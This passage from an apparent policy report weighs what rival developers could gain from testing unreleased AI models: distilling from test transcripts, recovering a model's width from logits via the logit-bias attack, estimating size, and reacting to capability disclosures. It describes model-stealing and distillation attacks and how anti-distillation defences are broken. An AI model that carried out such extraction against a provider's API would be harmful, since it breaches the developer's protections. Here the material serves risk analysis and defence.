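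An older form of distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. This teaches the student more per token. Ordinary APIs don't reveal enough information to do it, but a tester with access to logits could.

The second use is to imitate reasoning traces. The formula is the same, but the target is now the teacher's working followed by its answer. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, with no indication of how to find it. The rival therefore needs the traces, or something close to them, but developers usually hide the traces from customers.

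The third use is to have the teacher grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, so that training strengthens the attempts the teacher scores highly. CNAS points out that the value of a strong grader depends on the task. Anyone can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but only a very capable model can judge whether a program rewritten in another language still has all its features.

Grading requires continuous access to the teacher model, because the student writes its attempts during training and the teacher has to score them as they appear. Old transcripts can't provide those scores, so at most a rival could train its own grader on any scores it had saved. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, suspects that DeepSeek's small number of grading requests to Claude served a purpose like this, and doubts that strong outside graders add much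 anyway. The danger from test transcripts is therefore almost entirely that a rival could train a model to imitate the responses in them.

### From 1,000 examples to 800,000

Two results from early 2025 still shape expectations of how much data is needed to imitate a model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples, going through them two or three times. The best-known of these models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1, the model it was trained to imitate. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9%. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that this required around 4 billion tokens of data, or about 5,000 per sample.

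Small models also scored higher when trained to imitate a stronger model than when trained with reinforcement learning alone. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek found a student distilled from R1 averaged 71.55 across its benchmarks, while a counterpart trained only with reinforcement learning averaged 58.45.

At almost the same time, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues published s1. They also trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, using only 1,000 problems with reasoning traces from a Gemini model, and it reached 50% on AIME. Training on their full pool of 59,000 examples brought little further improvement.

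The 1,000 worked problems were too few to teach the student competition mathematics, but it had already seen a vast amount of mathematics in its original training. The examples taught it to write out long working, check its steps and try something else when stuck, all of which it could already do to some extent but rarely did. A small set of examples can bring out habits like these and establish the format of the answers, but it can't supply knowledge that the student lacks. The better score of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student suggests that having much more data helped, although the two students did not start from exactly the same model.

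A small set of transcripts can still matter a great deal if reinforcement learning follows. Suppose a student model solves a hard task once in 1,000 attempts. It has a 6% chance of succeeding at least once in a batch of 64 attempts, so training usually has no success to strengthen. If imitation first raises the success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 96%. These numbers are invented, but Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) observed this effect in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. Imitation did more than reinforcement learning to increase the share of problems a student could solve given many tries, while reinforcement learning did more to improve accuracy on the first try. Students trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning were the most accurate.

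Model developers describe imitation in much the same way. Lambert calls it the start of a long process and says the datasets for this stage now contain on the order of a million prompts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the American company Zyphra, treats distilled data mostly as a "cold start" and credits reinforcement learning with the big gains in ability. Epoch AI roughly guesses that distillation could reduce the computing power a developer needs severalfold across a broad range of skills, though probably not tenfold. The reduction can be much larger for a narrow skill.

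### A few thousand agent transcripts

Tests for cyberattacks and autonomy mostly produce agent transcripts, which record a model issuing commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. A few thousand of these can be enough for a large gain. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on 2,852 transcripts of command-line work. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 41.6% to 55.8%. On the related Terminal-Bench 2.1, the score was still rising as the training set grew from 1,000 transcripts to the full set.

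Other teams had trained the same Qwen model on much more data and got worse results. One used 32,000 transcripts and reached 52.8%, and another used 327,200 and reached 49.4%. Zou and colleagues attribute their result to long, demanding tasks. Their transcripts average 53 turns, compared with averages of 4 to 16 in nine other datasets they examined. The student also improved at tasks beyond the command line, which suggests that transcripts from narrow tests can teach broader skills. On a test of office automation, for example, its pass rate rose from 5.5% to 17.2%.

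But the teacher model in this experiment was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a Chinese developer could get these transcripts without using an American model. The difficult part was inventing 1,535 good tasks. Outside testers bring their own tasks, so a rival's testers would have done that part before the test began.

A more capable teacher doesn't necessarily help, either. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) collected 8,100 successful transcripts from each of four models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on Terminal-Bench 2.0, at 69.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored lowest, at 39.3%. But a 32-billion-parameter student scored 15.5% after training on Claude's transcripts and 20.6% after training on DeepSeek's. Claude finished in about four turns on average, while DeepSeek took about seven and inspected files before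 changing them. When Yang and colleagues excluded the relevant inspections from the training signal, the student's score fell more than when they excluded the same number of turns at random.

*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) similarly found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest model in its comparison but the weakest teacher. Lambert has also seen smaller, unexpected models turn out to be the best teachers.

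A rival may still have something to learn from a stronger model. Yang and colleagues deliberately used tasks that all four teachers could solve, but a developer should worry about tasks that only the unreleased model can solve, because no other teacher can provide successful transcripts of those. Failed transcripts might also be useful. When Yang and colleagues trained the same student on 2,500 failed DeepSeek transcripts, it scored 16.1%, slightly better than when they trained it on 8,100 successful ones from Claude. A much smaller student learned little from the failures.

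A student trained on saved transcripts may make a mistake early in a task, land in a situation the teacher never faced, and then make further mistakes. More transcripts won't fully fix this. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) explains that researchers have therefore sought the teacher's advice on the student's own attempts, which requires the teacher to still be available. However, better training methods can get more out of a fixed set of transcripts. In *Agentic-DPO* (2026), a small student learned as much from a quarter of the expert transcripts as it did from all of them with ordinary imitation.

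### Hidden reasoning and altered outputs

How much a rival would gain from a tester's access to raw reasoning traces depends on how well it can manage without them.

In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained one model to write plausible reasoning to fit another model's answers and summaries, then used that reasoning to teach a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. On a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics questions, the student scored 27.6% when trained only on the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and 43.7% when the invented reasoning was added. The invented reasoning had to be good enough to learn from, but it did not have to match GPT-5.4 mini's actual reasoning.

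The same student also scored 43.7% when it learned directly from DeepSeek R1's traces, which anyone can read. R1 was about as good as GPT-5.4 mini at these questions, so a rival with R1 didn't need to reconstruct anything. Zhang and colleagues expect their method to matter most when the teacher is much better than anything the rival has.

Javaheri and colleagues then compared reconstructed reasoning with the original traces, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. The gap between the two nearly vanished after the students underwent reinforcement learning. Raw traces are therefore less valuable than developers fear, at least for mathematics and for students with no more than 3 billion parameters, which is all the experiment covered. The result may not hold for long agent tasks.

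Developers can also try to make a model's output less useful for training. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) defines this aim with two conditions. A student model trained on the altered output should be less accurate than one trained on the original by more than a large margin δ, and the teacher model's accuracy should fall by no more than a small margin ε.

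One such defence, antidistillation sampling, nudges the teacher model towards tokens that are likely to harm a student model's training. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) targets the few sentences that the rest of the reasoning depends on. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the style instead, for example by having the model briefly analyse an unrelated topic such as cooking or marine biology before starting on the problem.

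Reasoning summaries are one defence already in use. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leak of Claude Code's source code revealed another, in which Anthropic could insert descriptions of fake tools into the model's instructions.

Antidistillation sampling has not held up well under closer examination. It can cut a student's accuracy by about 40% while cutting the teacher's by 20%, but Libon and colleagues recovered much of the student's loss by deleting repetitive passages before training. Javaheri and colleagues tested it at three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the two weaker settings had almost caught up with a student of the unaltered teacher. The damage lasted only at the strongest setting, which left the teacher hardly worth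 copying.

Even the mildest of these settings would distort a safety test, so a developer would have to switch this defence off for testers and protect the transcripts another way.

### How much a test would produce

Two hypothetical tests illustrate how much data red-teaming could produce. In the first, 20 people each hold 100 conversations a day with the model for five days, which produces 10,000 transcripts. In the second, an automated suite runs 500 agent tasks ten times under each of five settings, such as different scaffolds or levels of safeguards. This produces 25,000 transcripts, or 1.25 billion tokens if each transcript is 50,000 tokens long.

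| Material | Number of items | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Manual test (illustration) | 10,000 conversations | 100–250 million |
| Automated test (illustration) | 25,000 agent transcripts | 1.25 billion |
| Zou and colleagues' training set | 2,852 agent transcripts | not stated |
| *DiscoveryRSI* training set | 2,397 agent transcripts | 291 million |
| Data for the distilled R1 models | 800,000 samples | about 4 billion |
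| DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude (February disclosure) | over 150,000 exchanges | 1.4–3.6 billion |
| MiniMax's alleged use of Claude (February disclosure) | over 13 million exchanges | over 100 billion |
| Alibaba's alleged use of Claude (September disclosure) | over 151 million exchanges | no estimate |

The manual test yields 1/15 as many items as the smallest campaign in Anthropic's February disclosure, 1/1,300 as many as the largest, and about 1/15,000 of Alibaba's alleged total from September. The test's token count assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per conversation, the range used for exchanges with Claude in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. The article concludes that even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to have more than a negligible effect on the company's next model.

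The automated test is harder to dismiss because it has nearly nine times as many transcripts as Zou and colleagues used. Comparing its transcript count with DeepSeek's and MiniMax's exchange counts understates its size, because an agent may send the model a new request at every turn. With 50 turns per transcript, the test would involve 1.25 million exchanges, about eight times DeepSeek's February total and about a tenth of MiniMax's.

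Fifty thousand tokens per transcript is a modest assumption. The transcripts behind *DiscoveryRSI* (2026), a system that trains a model to generate research hypotheses, average about 121,000. But that project trained directly on only 2% of its tokens and used the rest as context. If a rival selected as strictly, it would train directly on under 27 million of the 1.25 billion tokens. Most projects are less strict, though they usually still train only on what the model wrote, not on what its tools returned.

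The variety of the tasks also matters. Libon and colleagues distinguish the number of queries an attacker can make from the number of distinct prompts it has, because good prompts are harder to get. Measured by distinct prompts, the automated test is much smaller, since its 25,000 runs cover only 500 tasks. AISI's ten attempts at its simulated network attack could have produced up to a billion tokens, nearly as many as the whole invented suite, but all ten were at the same task.

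### Which tests would teach a rival something new

A manual test of a model that is about to go on sale would give a rival very little to train on. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini, a small commercial model, at only $173.28. A leading model costs far more per query, but a rival that found a way to buy access would only have to wait for the release. Red-teamers' conversations are also poorly suited to training. In many of them, someone tries to get a harmful answer and the model declines, so a model trained to imitate them would mostly learn to decline.

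Multiple-choice tests would teach a rival model even less, because a transcript without reasoning may contain only a letter. Agent tests on ordinary programming fall somewhere in between. Their transcripts are the right kind for training, but Chinese developers already have capable teacher models of their own for this work, and Claude's transcripts might be worse than the ones those models produce.

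The most useful transcripts would come from long agent tasks in a field where the unreleased model is well ahead, run with safeguards relaxed and full reasoning recorded. Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a developer moves into a new field where American models have a large lead, because a first set of good examples gives later training something to build on. Cyberattacks could be such a field, and a tester's logs might contain examples that no customer could buy. If the model had completed a long simulated attack, the rival's engineers could also learn how it did so by reading the transcript, even without training a model on it.

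Even a few thousand transcripts of this kind would not be enough to reproduce the model. The rival would still need a capable model to train, suitable tasks for reinforcement learning and the computing power to run it. But the transcripts could let the rival skip the period in which its own model fails so consistently that it has nothing to learn from. *Fisher-R1* (2026) shows how few transcripts this can take. It used 3,851 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to prepare a model for reinforcement learning in statistical analysis, chosen from 4,611 by checking their conclusions against known answers. Testers could select transcripts in a similar way, since their tests already record which attempts succeeded.

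No published experiment has used transcripts from a real pre-release test. An American developer could run one using test transcripts from a model it has since replaced, in a harmless field where that model used to lead, such as advanced physics. It would train identical copies of an open-weight student model on different material, then put them all through the same reinforcement learning. One copy would train on the test transcripts, another would train on the same number of transcripts from the best open-weight model on the same tasks, and a third would go straight to reinforcement learning. A fourth could train on the test transcripts with summaries in place of the raw reasoning.

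The difference in performance between the first two copies on unseen tasks would measure the marginal leakage. Comparing the first copy with the fourth would show whether raw reasoning needs special protection. The developer should repeat the comparison with 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 transcripts. It should also use a student close to the frontier, because most of these studies used students far smaller than the models a rival would want to improve.

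## What a model's answers reveal about its architecture and size

A model's answers also contain clues to how its developer built it. The most precise clue is in the logits, the scores the model gives every possible next token. A tester who sees enough of them can calculate the model's width, one of the basic numbers in its design. A tester without logits can still estimate the model's size more roughly, for example from how quickly it answers and how many obscure facts it gets right.

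### How logits reveal the width

Before a language model chooses its next token, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector. The length of this list is the model's width, *d*. The model then multiplies the hidden vector *h* by a fixed matrix *W* to get the logits *z*:

*z* = *W* *h*

*W* has one row for each token in the vocabulary and is the same for every prompt. A model may have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens but a width of only a few thousand, so it calculates all 100,000 logits from a few thousand numbers, and the logits can't all vary independently.

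Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two. Its hidden vector is (*a*, *b*), and its matrix makes the five logits *a*, *b*, *a* + *b*, 2*a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. A tester sends three prompts:

| Prompt | Hidden vector (the tester can't see this) | Logits (the tester sees these) |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 4, −1 |
| Second | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 7, 2 |
| Third | (5, 0) | 5, 0, 5, 10, 5 |

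The third set of logits is exactly twice the second minus the first. However many prompts the tester sends, every new set will be some combination of the first two, so the tester can tell, without knowing *W*, that the width must be two. If the width were three, the third set would normally not be a combination of the first two.

With a real model, the tester collects more than *d* sets of logits and counts how many are independent. Rounding errors make every set look slightly independent, so the tester calculates singular values, which measure how far the data extends in each independent direction, and looks for a sudden drop in their size. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. The number of large singular values rose with each query until it reached 2,048, then stopped. On five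 of the six open models they tested, their estimate of the width was off by at most one. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

### What researchers recovered in 2024

At the time, OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but a setting called "logit bias" let users add up to 100 to the logits of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues used this setting to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a reference token. They then subtracted the bias to find the difference between each token's logit and the reference token's. They could rebuild the full set of logits by repeating this across the vocabulary.

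OpenAI gave the researchers permission to attack five of its models. They found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for $1 or $2 each. Finding the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed those two results but asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers also recovered the whole matrix *W*, apart from an unknown change of coordinates, for ada ($4) and babbage ($12).

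Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, developed a very similar method at about the same time. They estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo had a width of about 4,096, which made public an estimate of the number OpenAI wanted to withhold. They also showed that customers can use the restrictions on a model's logits as a signature to detect an unannounced change of model. In a joint test, the same check could show whether a developer had secretly switched models.

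Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper suggests forbidding users from combining logit bias with log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. It also suggests disguising the model's width by adding random numbers to the hidden vector and matching columns to *W*. The researchers made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide this way, using additions designed to be too small to affect its predictions materially.

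### Estimating size without logits

Width alone is a poor guide to size. A standard dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, has roughly 12 × *L* × *d*² parameters, where *L* is the number of layers and *d* is the width. With a width of 4,096, that is about 6.4 billion parameters for 32 layers and 16 billion for 80. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token and can be many times larger at the same width.

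Outsiders usually estimate a closed model's size from its price and speed, since a larger model costs more to run and answers more slowly on the same hardware. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the uncertainty of these estimates at a factor of two or more, because outsiders don't know which chips the company uses or how many requests it processes together.

Li proposes estimating a model's size by asking it about obscure facts. A model can work out the answer to a puzzle, but it has to store a fact like the year a little-known museum opened, and storage takes parameters. Li wrote 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity and tested 93 open-weight models of known size. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li then used this relationship to estimate the size of closed models, including Claude Fable 5 at about 3.5 trillion parameters,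 with a 90% range from 1.1 trillion to 11.2 trillion.

These estimates can be too low when a model often declines to answer. Li's method gives an estimate of about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 but only 236 billion for the later Opus 4.8. Li doesn't think the model shrank, because Opus 4.8 declines to answer far more often, which lowers its score.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) instead estimates size from how often a model can supply the next word in passages from 37 famous texts, including the Bible and *Alice in Wonderland*. Larger models memorise more of these texts. The method works well for dense models but gives only a minimum for mixtures of experts, which can be far below the true size. For Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters, the minimum was 111 billion. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was 433 billion,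 which is compatible with Li's estimate but doesn't narrow it much.

| Method | What it estimates | Error on models of known size |
|---|---|---|
| Counting independent logits (Carlini and colleagues) | Width | At most 1 for five of six models |
| Price and speed | Parameters used per token | A factor of 2 or more |
| Obscure facts (Li) | Total parameters | Median factor of 1.48; 90% range of 3.2 times either way |
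| Famous texts (Nikolić) | Minimum total parameters | Dense models: within a factor of 2. Mixtures of experts: minimum is 11–86% of the true size |

The error for price and speed is Li's general figure, not the result of a test on known models.

Answers can also show whether a new model is an update of an earlier one or was trained from scratch. APIs that charge by the token report how many tokens each prompt contained, so users can partly work out how the model splits up text. Developers normally choose this method before training begins, so a change suggests they trained the new model from scratch. Li compares mistakes instead, because models that share weights tend to invent the same false answers to obscure questions. Successive GPT-5 releases rarely gave the same false answers, which suggests OpenAI had retrained the model each time.

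### What testers with special access could add

Once a model goes on sale, a rival can estimate its size from its price, speed and factual recall, so testing the model before release would only give the rival those estimates earlier. But testers with deeper access than customers can get information that customers can't.

Full logits would again give them the width. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows that if the model passes its hidden vectors through a narrower layer just before the end, the shape of the logits can reveal that too. The paper goes only this one step further, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond the last layer.

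A developer could let testers estimate the probability of rare, dangerous answers without revealing the width. The attack requires the logits of more than *d* tokens for each prompt, while the tester needs only the logits of the tokens in the answers being studied. The developer could release a limited number of logits per prompt, or disguise the width the way Carlini and colleagues did.

Testers who ran the model on their own hardware could also estimate its size from its speed more accurately, because they would know the chips and could control how many requests it handled at once. But they would need the weights or something close to them, and a rival with the weights could read the whole architecture directly.

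A rival who saw only the model's answers and logits would not learn most of what made it good, including what data it was trained on, how the developer designed its reinforcement learning, and which experiments had failed. Knowing the model's size would not reveal these things either. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.

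Documents and conversations with staff are a more serious risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a similar explanation about Claude Mythos Preview, when Anthropic withheld the details of a research advance from the public but told outside reviewers more.

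### What a rival could do with the clues

Competent developers would gain little from learning another model's width or parameter count. Developers already choose these numbers by training small models and extrapolating from the results, and the best choice depends on their own data and chips. They can also study the published designs of large open-weight models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion parameters) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion). Even Carlini and colleagues, who recovered a whole layer, saw "no immediate practical consequences" of knowing it.

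Signs of an unfamiliar design would be more useful. If testers noticed that an unreleased model hardly slowed down as prompts grew from a few pages to several books, they might conclude that the developer had found a less computationally demanding replacement for standard attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. They would not know how the replacement worked, but the rival might assign researchers to the problem. This evidence would be weaker if they tested the model through an API, because the developer could have used more chips for long prompts.

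Unexpectedly low training compute could change a rival's plans in the same way, and outsiders have often estimated it badly. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms. Anthropic had made a similar correction before, when it contacted a writer to explain that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025).

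### Why outside estimates of compute go wrong

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two ways to estimate training compute that a developer hasn't reported. One starts from the hardware and how long the developer used it, and the other counts the operations that the model's architecture and data would require.

Estimates of a model's training compute based on a company's hardware can easily be too high, because the company also uses its computing power for experiments and paying customers. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Those totals are weak evidence of the size of any one training run. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt used Anthropic's overall computing supply to guess that Mythos took about 10²⁷ operations.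 His guess may still be right, since Kaplan's statement applies to most of the year's models, not all.

Training a dense model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. For a mixture of experts, *N* is the number of parameters used per token. Outsiders rarely know *D*, so they often assume a fixed number of training tokens per parameter, *r*. The estimate then becomes 6 × *r* × *N*², so if *N* is off by a factor of two, the estimate is off by a factor of four.

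Vladimir Nesov, an independent forecaster of AI compute, revised an estimate in this way after the disclosure, in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Nesov had thought that Claude Opus 4.x used about 650 billion parameters per token and 120 training tokens per parameter, which gives about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Nesov now guesses 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10²⁵. The revision lowered the parameter count by less than a third and the estimated compute by about three-quarters.

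A tester who had only the model's answers would therefore have been unlikely to discover how little compute Anthropic used. The tester would have needed training records or an engineer willing to disclose the information. Even if the tester knew *r*, an estimate of *N* could be wrong by a factor of 3.2, as in Li's 90% range, which would make the compute estimate wrong by a factor of 10.

Chinese developers now have the information anyway. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) and IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) both reported the disclosure in China within a day. According to IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that publishing the figure put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage but thought the matter too important to keep secret. The figure should encourage companies short of chips, because it suggests that better algorithms can make up for some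 of the shortage. But Chinese companies already had good reason to look for such algorithms, and Anthropic did not publish its own.

### Open-weight developers have less to hide

If American developers of closed models and Chinese developers of open-weight models tested each other's unreleased models, the Chinese side would gain most of the architectural clues. When Moonshot or DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, anyone can read its width, number of layers and arrangement of experts. An American tester would learn these details only a few weeks early, but a Chinese tester might learn something about an American model that its developer never meant to publish.

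The division isn't strictly national, since Alibaba keeps the weights of some Qwen models private and OpenAI has released some open-weight models. Releasing a model's weights doesn't reveal the training data or the reinforcement-learning recipe, so Chinese developers still have those to protect.

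## What a rival gains from knowing a model's capability level

The main purpose of testing a model is to score its capabilities, and clues to its architecture are a by-product. Although the scores don't directly help a rival build anything, they show how far ahead or behind the other side is, and sometimes that an ability the rival thought was years away already exists.

Guest and Williams use "unintended capabilities disclosure" to mean that information about the level of a country's offensive or dual-use AI gets out against its government's wishes. They distinguish this from the spread of know-how, which they call "proliferation", and exclude anything a government chooses to reveal. In a joint test, both governments would have agreed to some disclosure, so only what the testers learned beyond what was agreed would count.

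### How a rival could use a score

Guest and Williams describe three ways a rival's knowledge of a model's capability level could harm national security. The rival could change its strategy, for example by investing in more sophisticated cyberattacks after learning that the other country has excellent AI-based cyber defences. It could target a weakness, such as unreliable AI in critical infrastructure. Or it could act more boldly because it no longer has to allow for unknown capabilities.

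The last of these mostly hurts a country that turns out to be weaker than its rival feared. If CAISI found that an unreleased Chinese model was poor at cyberattacks, Beijing would no longer benefit from American uncertainty about the model's abilities. But a strong result can help the country that reveals it. In June 2026, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, said that China needed its own Mythos as a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability" (Shen, 2026, *Mutually assured disruption*). Such a model could deter the United States only if the United States knew about it.

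### Proof that something can be done

Suppose a laboratory is considering a $10 million project that would be worth $50 million if it worked. If the laboratory puts the chance of success at 10%, the expected value is $5 million and the project isn't worth funding. Then a competitor demonstrates that the idea works. The laboratory still doesn't know how the competitor did it, but if it now puts its own chance of success at 60%, the expected value rises to $30 million.

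The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 had this effect, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). The United States knew about the Soviet programme but had underestimated it. President Eisenhower made speed a priority for the American programme only after the launch, and the first American satellite followed four months later. South Africa, by contrast, assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had built five more by 1990 without setting off a race.

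The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 is the closest AI equivalent. One Chinese technology account observed that Anthropic was withholding its strongest model while telling everyone exactly how strong it was. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, Anthropic also said some of the model's cyber abilities had emerged from general improvements, without deliberate training. A rival could conclude that it didn't need a separate cyber programme and should keep improving its models' general abilities.

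Chinese officials reacted over several months. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reported in July that, after the April request for access, they had met Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss locking down access to China's own top models. In August they were considering a list of countermeasures, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*. In a September article, Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. China's internet regulator published a new AI governance framework the next day, with "loss of control" as a core risk, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). The regulator must have started work on the framework well before Chen's article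 appeared, so the timing is weak evidence that Mythos prompted it.

Chinese developers soon came close to Mythos on some tasks. PC Format's *Szybko poszło. Chiny ponoć już mają AI porównywalną w niektórych scenariuszach* (2026) reports that by late June researchers had found Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with suitable prompting, comparable to Mythos on selected tasks in finding software vulnerabilities, although it remained behind the newest American models in general use. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after the Mythos announcement. If the test conditions were similar, K3's results on AISI's simulated network attack put it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an American model from February, but behind Mythos Preview.

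Earlier leads lasted about as long. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI previewed o1. In June, Fortune (2026) put DeepSeek V4 at about the level of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, three to four months after those models were released.

None of this shows that the Mythos announcement sped up Chinese developers. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 less than three months later, so it had probably started most of the work before April. The announcement may have changed what Chinese developers worked on next, and it clearly alarmed officials. But Anthropic had published the information that alarmed them, so a Chinese red team with early access would only have alarmed them sooner.

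### Whether knowledge makes a race more dangerous

Disclosure could also affect how carefully each side develops AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

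A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2. If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half that capability. If both know both capabilities, the weaker team takes no precautions, and the stronger one takes as many as it can without losing its lead, so its safety level equals the gap between them (up to 1). The formulas then give these risks:

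| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own | Risk of disaster if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.7 | 10% | 90% |
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 40% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities makes an unequal race safer because the leader can see that it has room to be careful. It makes a close race far more dangerous, and on average this increase in risk outweighs the reduction in unequal races. Teams are safest when they don't know even their own capability, and the risk in this example is then zero. But Armstrong and colleagues find that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both enmity (*e*) and μ are low.

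Emery-Xu and colleagues change the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their version a team with a lead of *d* wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*))

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. At *m* = 0 the result is pure luck, and as *m* grows even a tiny lead becomes certain victory.

Suppose two equally capable teams are both taking full precautions and *e* is again 1, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. One team considers cutting its safety from 1 to 0.9 to gain a lead of 0.1. If *m* = 1, its chance of winning rises only to 52%, and after allowing for the 10% risk of disaster, its payoff falls to 0.47. If *m* = 50, its chance of winning rises to 99% and its payoff to 0.89, so it reduces its safety, and its rival has good reason to do the same.

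When small leads matter little, even teams that know they are close have no reason to take risks. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, private knowledge is more dangerous because weak teams take risks without knowing whether they need to.

It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one and developers know which investments will pay off. Both conditions hold for much of current AI development. But the race has had no end point so far, and companies that fall behind for a few months stay in business. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research soon, so that a short lead grows quickly, should assume a high *m* and worry more about disclosure. RAND's concern about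 a lead of "even just months" also implies high decisiveness.

Both formal models also leave out proof of feasibility. Each team's capability is fixed from the start, so learning about a rival can change how much risk a team takes but can't help it catch up. Both models assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count too, the race became more dangerous because each team got less of the benefit of its own caution. In their plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

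### When a rival looks stronger than it is

Supporters of disclosure can reply that countries sometimes race because they overestimate a rival. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States quickly built up its own force. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

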